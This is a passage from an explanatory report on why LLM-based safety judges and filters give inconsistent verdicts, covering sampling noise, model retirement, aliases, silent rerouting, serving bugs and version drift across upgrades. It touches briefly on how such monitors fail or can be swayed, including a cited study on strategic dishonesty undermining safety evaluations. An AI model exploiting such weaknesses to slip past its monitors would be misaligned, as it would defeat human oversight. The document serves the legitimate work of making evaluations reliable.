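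Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and 4.8 (May 2026) return an error for any non-default value of the three settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit them. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 also rejects a temperature of 0.

The same study shows how the change can affect published results. Claude Opus 4.6, run at temperature 0, graded sixteen of the study's models, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the other four with the same prompt and parser. Opus 4.8 doesn't accept temperature 0, so the judges for the two groups differed in sampling settings as well as version. When other judges regraded 100 answers, they agreed with the original grades 89–94% of the time, so the effect was probably modest.

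Older models that accept temperature 0 can still be used until their providers retire them. The flip rates of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini are only a rough guide to newer models, which may vary less at their default settings. Repeating calls to a newer model shows how much its answers vary.

### What repetition buys

If a judge flags an item with probability *p* on each call, two calls disagree when one flags it and the other doesn't. The chance of that is

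$$d = 2p(1-p)$$

For an item that the judge flags in 80% of calls, *d* is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Taking the majority of several calls replaces *p* with the chance that the majority flags the item. With five calls, that chance is

$$P_5 = 10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.942$$

Two separate majority votes then disagree about 11% of the time (2 × 0.942 × 0.058). The table gives the same calculation for other items.

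| Share of calls that flag the item | Two single calls disagree | Two majorities of five disagree | Two majorities of nine disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 32% | 11% | 4% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls works well on items whose answers were already fairly stable, but hardly at all on borderline ones. A filter that makes five calls for every message costs five times as much to run and still can't answer the closest cases consistently. Sending only the items with split votes to a person would be cheaper.

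Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. In the earlier comparison of two chatbots, the grader flagged 30 of one chatbot's 200 replies and 34 of the other's. Suppose it has a 50% chance of flagging each of 20 replies from each chatbot and is consistent on the rest. The variance of the number of flags from run to run is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the replies, which is 5 for each chatbot and 10 for the difference between them. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore about 3.2 flags, so grader noise alone could easily produce a gap of 4. Averaging the counts over five runs reduces the standard deviation to 1.4, and a gap of 4 would then probably reflect a real difference, at least on these 400 replies.

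As with the harmful stories, voting and averaging leave a consistent error in place. *LLM Judges as Raters* concludes that repeated runs only make a biased estimate more precise. Nine of its twelve judges met the study's reliability threshold with a single run, yet their scores were wrong in ways specific to each judge. Changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved their average severity by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

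### What to report

Researchers who publish results from an LLM judge should report how many times the judge scored each item and how often its verdicts changed. Otherwise, as Tamba argues, readers can mistake noise in the verdicts for a property of the model under test.

The flip rate needs a definition, because two common ones give very different numbers. The first is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 32% for an item that gets one answer in 80% of runs and a second answer in the rest. The second is the share of items with any disagreement across runs, which rises with the number of runs. The same item has a 59% chance of showing a disagreement in four runs and a 99% chance in twenty. Under the second definition, a tool's flip rate can therefore look worse just because its developer ran each item more times.

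The result also needs an interval that includes run-to-run variation. Five verdicts on one reply give little information about other replies, so treating five runs over 200 replies as 1,000 independent verdicts makes the interval too narrow. A better method is the bootstrap, in which the developer draws many random samples of the replies with replacement, keeps all the runs on each reply together, and measures how much the result varies. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, uses a similar method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each graded the same 52 submissions four times. The benchmark reports how often all four runs agreed on the overall grade, on each pass decision and on each rubric item, with intervals from 20,000 resamples of whole papers.

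Rerunning the judge on saved replies measures only the judge's variation. The chatbot under test also varies, so measuring the total variation requires new replies from the chatbot as well as new verdicts from the judge. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models with 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal under some settings and compliance under others. Any two runs would differ less often than this, because these figures count every prompt that got mixed results across the 20 runs. Still, a safety score based on one reply per prompt depends partly on chance.

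## How the model behind a tool changes

Chance and rounding change a tool's verdicts even when the weights stay the same. Even if the tool's developer changes nothing, the provider can also retire the model, point an alias at a newer version, reroute requests for one named model to another, change the machines and software that run the model, or send requests to a faulty server.

A model's retirement is the easiest change to notice because the tool stops working. After any other change, the tool still gets answers that look normal. Providers usually announce alias moves and reroutes, so developers can find the dates in the release notes. A serving fault is the hardest change to notice because even the provider may not know about it at first.

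### Retirement

The Claude API returns a 404 ("not found") error for requests to a retired model, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and access ended on November 30. The undated alias claude-sonnet-4-5 stopped working at the same time, so developers who used it got the same error, not a newer Sonnet.

In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its only dated snapshot shut down. OpenAI's deprecations page now lists the same shutdown date for both names, December 11, 2026.

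An error is easy to notice only if the tool's code reports it. If the reply grader treats "no flag found" as a pass, it will rate every reply as safe once its base model is retired. Someone would probably question a harmful-reply rate of exactly zero, but a live filter that passes everything could go unnoticed for longer.

Retiring a model also prevents researchers from reproducing the results published with it. By mid-January 2027, OpenAI will have shut down all four models on which it tested its jailbreak filter, including gpt-4.1-mini, the filter's default. In April 2026, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, the judge that showed the 29-point order effect in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study. Fine-tuning, which means training a provider's model further on one's own examples, doesn't protect a developer either, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the models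 they came from.

A tool can lose parts other than the model. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for prompts stored on its servers and for its Evals service, which included hosted graders. A developer who kept a safety prompt on those servers had to move it into the tool's own code.

### Aliases that move

The model behind an alias can change quickly. According to Google's release notes, Google switched gemini-pro-latest to Gemini 3 Pro Preview on January 21, 2026. It planned to switch the alias again on March 6, according to its notice *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. A filter that used this alias would have had three base models between the start of the year and the second week of March, with no error at either switch.

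A model name that doesn't end in "latest" can also start pointing to a different model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in 19 months. They also scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on how openly they report changes after release. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publicly list the snapshot each alias currently points to. If last year's code used an alias from one of the other seven, a developer may have trouble working out which model produced last year's verdicts.

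### Rerouting

Rerouting is harder to anticipate because it can affect a developer who named an exact model. On October 8, 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash. It had released 3.7 Flash for general use eight weeks earlier, on August 13. The release notes list the deprecation and the rerouting in the same entry, with no period between them for testing the replacement.

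Google's other statements would not have led a developer to expect this. The June 2026 text of Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shut-down model as one that is "completely turned off". In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked whether a model name written into finished code would fail or redirect after the model was retired. Someone apparently on Google's team replied that it would fail with a 404 and that only gemini-flash-latest redirects. The reply mentions Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it dates from September 2026 or later, close to the October routing that contradicts it.

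Abraham and Bucknall report that, like Google, Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models, automatically moves requests for older Llama names to newer versions. Safety filters pass some Claude Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, but only the requests they flag, whereas Google's routing covers every request to the old name.

Rerouting requests to a newer model is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, which would otherwise go down overnight, and the newer model may well be more capable. For a safety benchmark, it is better for the request to fail, because a missing score does less damage than a score from the wrong judge. For a live filter, the better choice depends on whether its code blocks or passes messages that get no verdict.

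### Faults under an unchanged name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three serving bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The model names stayed the same, and the responses looked ordinary to developers.

The first bug began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made this much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. In a tool that holds long conversations, as Petri's auditor does, a fault like this could spoil a whole transcript and leave the next one unaffected.

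The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers. A person would spot these characters at once, but a parser that extracts only a score would miss them unless they broke the format.

The third bug matters most for judges because it affected how the software picks tokens. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token. The reply grader might then write a "6" or a "2" even though the model gave "7" a much higher probability. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

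In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, the setting that should always pick it. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding.

Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Willison (2025) linked to Anthropic's public status notice on September 9, five weeks after the first bug began. A safety team that graded a benchmark with Sonnet 4 in late August would have had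 no reason to doubt its results until then.

It's hard to say how many verdicts changed, because Anthropic gives the share of requests that went to the wrong server, and those requests didn't necessarily get wrong answers. At 0.8%, about 8 of 1,000 grading requests would have gone to the wrong server, probably too few to distinguish from a judge's ordinary noise. At 16%, it would have been about 160, enough to matter in a close comparison between two chatbots. Anthropic also states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

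The effect depended on where the developer bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs did not affect those platforms. Other differences between platforms are permanent. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. They also found that only one of seven hosting companies, Together AI, discloses each model's quantization, which is how coarsely the company rounds the weights to save memory.

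### What the providers promise

The three largest providers have written policies on retirement, and they differ on notice and on what happens afterward.

| Provider | Notice before retirement | What an old name returns afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | An error |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, and as little as about 2 weeks for previews | No answer through the standard service |
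| Google, for the Gemini API | Advance notice of no stated length; at least 2 weeks for previews, according to the forum reply | An error for some names, an answer from a newer model for others |

OpenAI promises the longest notice, six months, but it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and its shutdown schedule doesn't always match the promise. On October 14, 2026, it announced that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice for what most developers would call generally available models. GPT-5 got the full six months. For some models, a developer can negotiate dedicated capacity and keep using them after the shutdown, though a bank could presumably afford this more easily than a small research group.

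Anthropic gives less notice, but it also lists the earliest date it might retire each active model, which for current models is a year after release. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the June and November versions of Anthropic's sample comment filter, that date was October 15, 2026. The model is still active, but Anthropic could now announce its retirement at any time, and a developer who copied the sample code would then have about two months to replace it.

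Statements outside these policies are less reliable. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and o3 from ChatGPT in August 2025, VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company did not currently plan to deprecate older models in the API, the service that developers use. Ten months later, OpenAI announced the deprecation of o3 in the API. This did not quite break a promise, because the spokesperson had described only the company's current plans.

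A provider's retirement dates apply only to its own service. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude, and according to Abraham and Bucknall it listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days longer than Anthropic did. When a provider retires a model, a developer can sometimes keep using it for longer by moving the tool to another platform, though the filters and hardware there may differ. Dates can also differ between one company's platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer pointed out that one Google platform listed no shutdown date for that model while the other listed October 20, 2026.

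### The life of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro, once Google's strongest model, went through nearly all of these changes in 20 months. Google released a free experimental version on March 25, 2025, and a paid preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, on April 4. On May 6 it released a second preview, named for that date, and redirected requests for the March preview to it.

Developers were angry mainly because the model's name included a date. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long thread on Google's forum, one developer argued that a dated name implies a fixed snapshot and that no major provider had broken this convention before. Others replied that Google had labeled the model a preview and warned that previews could change. Both points are fair. Google had kept to its written terms, but a developer who records a dated name to make a study reproducible is relying on the date to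 mean that the model won't change.

One developer in the thread posted a response to a request for the March model, and its "model_version" field named the May model. Developers who checked that field could detect the silent switch. According to another post, the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had found an error in their published cost figures for the March model and could no longer rerun the model to correct them. One developer would have preferred the service to go offline, because an outage is obvious, while a change in behavior takes hours to trace.

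Google released the stable version, gemini-2.5-pro, on June 17, 2025. On June 26 it redirected the names of the March and May versions to the stable model. Code written in April with the March name could therefore have run on three models in under three months.

By June 2026, Google listed October 16, 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for the stable model. But in July, developers began to get 404 errors with the message that the model was no longer available. Google restored access and apologized, but new customers had more trouble getting access. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a developer reported that a newly created project got an error while Google's page still showed the October date. This is a particular problem for reproducibility because people who try to repeat someone else's study are often new users of the model.

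On September 18, Google officially limited the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, to have enough capacity. It added that the models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. On November 2, 45 days later, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026), which quotes Google's announcement. From December 1, all requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at that model's price. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash now go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notes.

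Both replacements come from a cheaper line of models than the originals. They may still be better at most tasks, but a developer who chose Pro for its careful reasoning now gets a Flash model under the Pro name. The change also affects published work. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of their six judges. If they reran their code this week with the same model name, that judge's verdicts would come from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

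Some tools will fail instead, because the newer models reject some kinds of requests that older models accepted. For example, TecAdmin lists a ban on prefilling, in which the developer writes the first few characters of the model's answer. Developers of judges sometimes prefill an opening brace to get clean JSON. A judge built that way may stop with an error after the switch, while a simpler one keeps running on a new model. The error is arguably better for the developer, because it reveals that something has changed.

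### Matching a safety evaluation to the model in use

Many developers choose a base model partly by the provider's published safety test results. Those results apply to the tool only if the provider tested the same system it now serves, and outsiders mostly can't check this. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), a paper at ICML, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None published everything an outsider would need to link a safety evaluation to the system that answers requests: a versioned name for the evaluated model, a version name in each response, and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation.

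The paper adds four small tests of behavior. Answers varied between different services running DeepSeek V3, between languages on a single service, and over 30 days of repeated identical prompts. Models also differed in how they steered away from a harmful request without refusing it. The paper draws only cautious conclusions about the causes because, without a public link between the evaluated model and the served one, outsiders cannot tell whether a given difference came from an update, a filter or the hardware. Rounding differences from batching could explain some of the variation over the 30 days.

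Abraham and Bucknall reached the same result with a separate sample of nine model developers. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none lets an outsider trace a response back to the evaluation of the model that produced it. They give the example of GPT-5, where OpenAI's safety report covers systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while software developers request gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't connect the names. Anthropic came closest to making responses traceable, since it names a fixed snapshot and states that it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions.

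A single researcher did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind it. Both studies measure documentation, so neither shows that a provider swapped a model after testing it. They do show that a developer has to rely on what the provider says. Independent testing would help, but six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

A host can tie a version's identifier directly to the model's files. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short code computed from the files, so any change to the files gives a different code. An evaluator who records the hash can request exactly that version later. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash, but this requires much less trust than relying on an alias.

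### Why old models go, and what preserving them does

Providers retire models mainly because of cost. They have to keep machines ready for every model they offer, however few people use it. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. Google gave capacity as its reason for closing the 2.5 models to new customers. In an email that a developer posted under the title *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it was retiring models to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models.

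Safety is the other reason to change a model, and the stronger one for changing it without renaming it. If a provider finds that a model helps people make weapons, few would want the fix to wait 60 days so that someone's benchmark results stay comparable. A model that never changed would also keep its faults, but fixing them can change its output. In September 2025, when Anthropic fixed a bug in how it picked tokens, the correct method could include slightly different tokens from before, and the company warned that some users might need to adjust their top_p setting.

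Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its models used in old safety studies are therefore still stored, and it could bring them back. It says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, and it acknowledges that retiring a model takes away researchers' access for ongoing and comparative studies.

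The promise doesn't include access, however, so a tool stops working when its base model is retired. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes one exception, Claude Opus 3, which the company retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying chatbot users, and to developers on request. Anthropic chose it for its character and its research interest and has not committed to doing the same for other models. A group whose judge is built on Opus 3 could apply for access and would probably get it, but there is no such route for a judge built on Claude 3 Haiku.

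Even a model that Anthropic brought back in 2030 would presumably run on newer chips and behind newer safety filters, so some borderline verdicts could still differ from the old ones.

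## What a new model version does to a tool's verdicts

When a provider retires a model or reroutes its requests, a safety tool's old prompt and threshold have to work with a new model. If the new model scores everything a little higher or lower, the developer can correct for this by moving the threshold. But the new model may also rank the items differently or give nearly all of them the same score, and moving the threshold fixes neither problem.

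### Three ways scores can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat an LLM judge as a measuring instrument. In their model, version *v* of the judge gives an item *x* the score

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\big)$$

The term *z*(*x*) is a list of numbers that describe how the item does on each criterion. Zhang and Yang's items were research proposals, with criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty. For the reply grader, the criteria might be how severe the subject is and how much practical detail the reply gives. The term *w*ᵥ lists the weight of each criterion, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. These weights are different from the billions of weights inside the model. The term *b*ᵥ is a constant added to every item's total. The function *g*ᵥ turns the total into a score, and a higher total always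 gives a higher score, at least before rounding. Nobody can observe these terms directly, so researchers have to infer from the scores which one has changed.

The table shows the reply grader's scores for ten invented replies before and after three different upgrades. Replies G to J are harmful, and the grader flags any reply that scores 7 or more.

| Reply | Old model | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
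|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| F | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| G (harmful) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| H (harmful) | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| I (harmful) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| J (harmful) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Flagged** | G, H, I, J | H, I, J | C, H, I, J | J |

If only *b* changes, every total moves by the same amount and the replies stay in the same order. In the table each score has dropped by 1, so the grader now misses reply G. Lowering the threshold to 6 restores the old verdicts, but until the developer notices the drop, the grader misses one harmful reply in four.

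If *w* changes, some items change order. Suppose the old version gave severity a weight of 0.25 and practical detail a weight of 0.75, and the new version swaps them. Reply C mentions a horrifying subject but explains nothing useful, so it gets 9 for severity and 1 for detail. Its overall score rises from 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3 to 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7. Reply G gives step-by-step instructions for a lesser crime, so it gets 4 for severity and 8 for detail. Its overall score falls from 7 to 5, which puts it below C.

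Any threshold low enough to catch G now also flags C and F. Converting old scores to new ones doesn't work either, because C and D both used to score 3, but C now scores 7 and D scores 2. The change is also easy to miss, since the average score is still 5.2 and the grader still flags four replies.

If *g* becomes nearly flat, the totals still differ but the scores barely do. With a threshold of 7, the tool catches one in four harmful replies, and with a threshold of 6 it flags all ten replies. The developer can't separate the replies again by adjusting these scores, although the model's written explanations may still describe the differences.

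### Three upgrades of open-weight judges

According to Zhang and Yang, people who plan for upgrades commonly assume the newer judge will be stricter. They tested this on open-weight models because they could run exact copies of both versions and rule out changes on a provider's servers. The upgrades were Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. The Qwen and Mistral models stayed the same size, while Gemma grew from 27 billion to 31 billion parameters.

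The judges scored a set of 348 research proposals that came from machine-learning conference submissions between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the submissions and identified flaws. For each upgrade, Zhang and Yang measured the change in the average score as

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean}(s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}})}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the two versions' scores. A positive Δ means that the new version is stricter. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before each stage of the experiment, so they couldn't choose their measures after seeing the results.

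| Upgrade | Average score, in standard deviations | Gap between sound and flawed proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed | Change beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% | 14 points |

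The third column shows the gap between the judge's scores for 12 sound and 12 flawed test proposals. A bigger gap is better, because a good judge should score the two groups very differently. The fourth column shows how much the selection would change if someone used the judge to pick the best 30% of proposals.

Some of that turnover would have happened without the upgrade. The judges ran at temperature 0.6, so Zhang and Yang had each version score the pool twice to see how much its own choices varied. Rerunning the same version would have produced most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral, while nearly all of Gemma's came from the upgrade.

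The new version of Qwen mainly shifted its scoring scale. The old version had scored sound proposals too low, and the new one scored them higher, so its leniency was probably an improvement. Even so, a tool with a fixed pass mark would have started passing more proposals as soon as the model changed.

The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals in a different order. Its average score changed little because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. It was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that reviewers liked least, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they liked best. The old version had overrated flawed proposals, so the new order may well be closer to the truth, but the old scores can't be converted into the new ones. Zhang and Yang fitted the best straight-line conversion to all 220 proposals in one of their sets, and it removed less than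 8% of the spread in individual proposals' score changes. The same was true for Qwen.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so anyone who used it to pick the top 30% would have been choosing mostly among ties.

The model still read the proposals. It wrote a different, specific justification for each one, and every answer parsed correctly. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for the flawed test proposals than for the sound ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), whereas the previous version did the reverse. The new version failed only at the last step, turning its assessment into a score. If this happened to the reply grader, a person who spot-checked its explanations would see nothing wrong, but a filter based on its scores would pass or block almost everything.

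The failure also depended on the prompt and the subject. Changing the temperature made no difference, but paraphrasing the instructions cut the share of test proposals that received the most common score from 90% to 65%, though the spread of scores stayed well below the old version's. On 48 code-review items, Mistral Small 3.2 still separated good items from bad ones, so a developer who had tested the upgrade on code reviews would have approved it.

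### Could the new model just know more?

A newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, so it might score a proposal differently because its training data included similar work. If that were the whole explanation, giving both versions the same information should close the gap between their scores. When Zhang and Yang gave the Qwen and Gemma judges the same short list of facts about each proposal, the gap shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more.

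The researchers also tried lists of irrelevant facts in the same format. These moved the scores at least as much as the real facts did, so the small effect of the lists came from the extra text in the prompt. The researchers had used a model to extract the real facts, which covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found. Better evidence, written by experts, might still bring two versions closer together.

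The prompt also swayed the old version more easily than the new one. When Zhang and Yang attached an authoritative-sounding list of another proposal's defects, the old Qwen's scores for sound proposals fell by 0.95 points and the new Qwen's by 0.30. People who want to get past a safety filter also write text to sway its judge, so the same upgrade could make a filter harder to fool while also changing its scoring scale.

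### How far the results apply to safety tools

An upgrade would probably change a smaller share of a safety judge's verdicts than of the verdicts on research proposals. Judging a proposal is partly a matter of taste, and many of the proposals were probably close to the cutoff. Most items that a safety judge sees are plain refusals or obviously harmless replies, which any version should get right. The hard cases near the threshold are more like the proposals.

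In another respect, a safety tool could change more, because providers deliberately retrain their models on what counts as harmful. Alloula and colleagues found that the base model's own standard for "unsafe" partly overrides the policy in a tool's prompt. A provider that loosened its rules on medical advice, for example, would change the verdicts of a medical filter without changing how the model rates research proposals. The code-review result also shows that the size and direction of a shift depend on the subject.

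Three upgrades are too few to show which kind of change is most common. But two of the three made the judge more lenient on average, so newer judges are not always stricter. The upgrades also show that a developer needs to check more than the average score, which is why Zhang and Yang propose a short test to run before an upgrade.

### Upgrades through a provider

Most safety tools run on a provider's servers, where the developer can't check the weights. Zhang and Yang also tested two upgrades of models hosted this way. Scores were stricter under GPT-5.5 than under GPT-5.4, both fixed snapshots, by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test proposals and by 0.73 on the larger pool. Boundary disagreement, the share of items the two versions put on opposite sides of the decision threshold, was 12.5% on the test proposals and 33% on the pool. GPT-5.5 separated sound from flawed proposals about as well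 as GPT-5.4 did, so the change looks mostly like a shift in the scoring scale.

A third of the verdicts changed, compared with an eighth on the small test set. With Gemma, the small set instead overstated the average shift. Replacing DeepSeek's "flash" model with its larger "pro" model made the scores 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, but that test used only the 48 proposals.

*LLM Judges as Raters* compared five model upgrades on 977 Brazilian student essays, graded from 0 to 1,000. It measured agreement with human scores using quadratically weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

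| Upgrade | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one release and much stricter in the next, so a developer couldn't have predicted the second change from the first. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five upgrades, which refuted the study's hypothesis of "silent drift", in which strictness changes but agreement stays the same.

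Correlation with human scores, another common measure, would not have revealed the largest of these shifts, because it ignores the level of the scores and reflects mainly how well the judge puts essays in order. It was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6. A school that used it to approve the upgrade would have seen a slight improvement, while its students' marks would have dropped by 133 points on average. All twelve judges in the study had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, although their average scores differed by as much as 219 points.

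The study used Amazon's cloud service to access all the models, so part of each change could come from the way Amazon served them. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, with only one set per essay. They are reasonable for comparing two versions, but a poor guide to the score an essay deserved.

### Changes in format that look like changes in ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of version drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The share of answers to programming problems that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran each answer with those marks left in. Many readers misread the drop as proof that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

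Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to another of the tests, in which GPT-4 had to say whether a number was prime. Its accuracy had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number in the test was prime. When they added numbers that weren't, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none. Neither version was really working out the answer, and only the default guess had changed.

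Both objections concern what the tests measured. Chen, Zaharia and Zou were still right that GPT-4's behavior had changed a lot in three months. For someone whose software ran the code automatically, an answer wrapped in formatting marks failed just as a wrong one did. The parser in Anthropic's sample comment filter has the same weakness. A developer can fix a format problem with a line of code, but a real loss of ability calls for a different model.

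The prime-number test also shows a problem that can arise when testing a safety judge. If the reply grader's developer tested a new model only on harmful replies, a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

When developers upgrade the judge model, they often rewrite its prompt to suit the new one. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, shows how much a prompt change alone can shift scores. ChatGPT graded the same eight stored answers from Gemini under three versions of a judging prompt, and the average scores out of 10 were 0.0, 8.0 and 10.0. All eight answers failed for breaking the required format under the first version, and none did under the other two.

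Eight answers is a very small sample, and the researchers chose their conditions partly to provoke format failures, so ordinary edits will usually matter less. The example still shows why a developer should change the model and the prompt one at a time. If both change at once and the scores move, the developer can't tell which change caused it, as happened with the refusal judge in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*.

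### Old scores next to new ones

Version drift does the most damage when people compare scores from two versions without knowing that the version changed. Suppose a school graded last year's essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, and the students wrote equally well in both years. According to *LLM Judges as Raters*, the average score would fall by 133 points, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. A teacher could reasonably conclude that something had gone badly wrong in the classroom.

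The same thing had already happened in safety research with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. Researchers used it widely to compare how often language models produce abusive text. It runs a specialized classifier, not a general language model, but Google retrained it from time to time, so the same text could get a different score later.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used a recent version of Perspective to rescore the saved outputs of all the models in HELM, a large benchmark to which Stanford researchers kept adding new models. The models' toxicity ranking changed even though their text had not, so the difference came from the scorer. Papers that compared copied older toxicity scores with fresh ones may therefore have drawn wrong conclusions about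 which method reduced toxicity most.

Pozzobon and colleagues could check this because the old outputs still existed. If a benchmark keeps only the scores, nobody can regrade the outputs with a single version of the judge. The same is true when the judge is a general model, and the old version of that model may also no longer exist. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* recommends a ban on pooling scores from different versions of a judge.

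### Does a newer model judge better?

The evidence so far is mixed on whether new models are better judges, although they are usually better at tasks such as coding and mathematics. Of the three open-weight upgrades, two improved the separation between sound and flawed proposals and one nearly eliminated it. In the essay study, agreement with people rose in two upgrades, fell in two and didn't clearly change in one.

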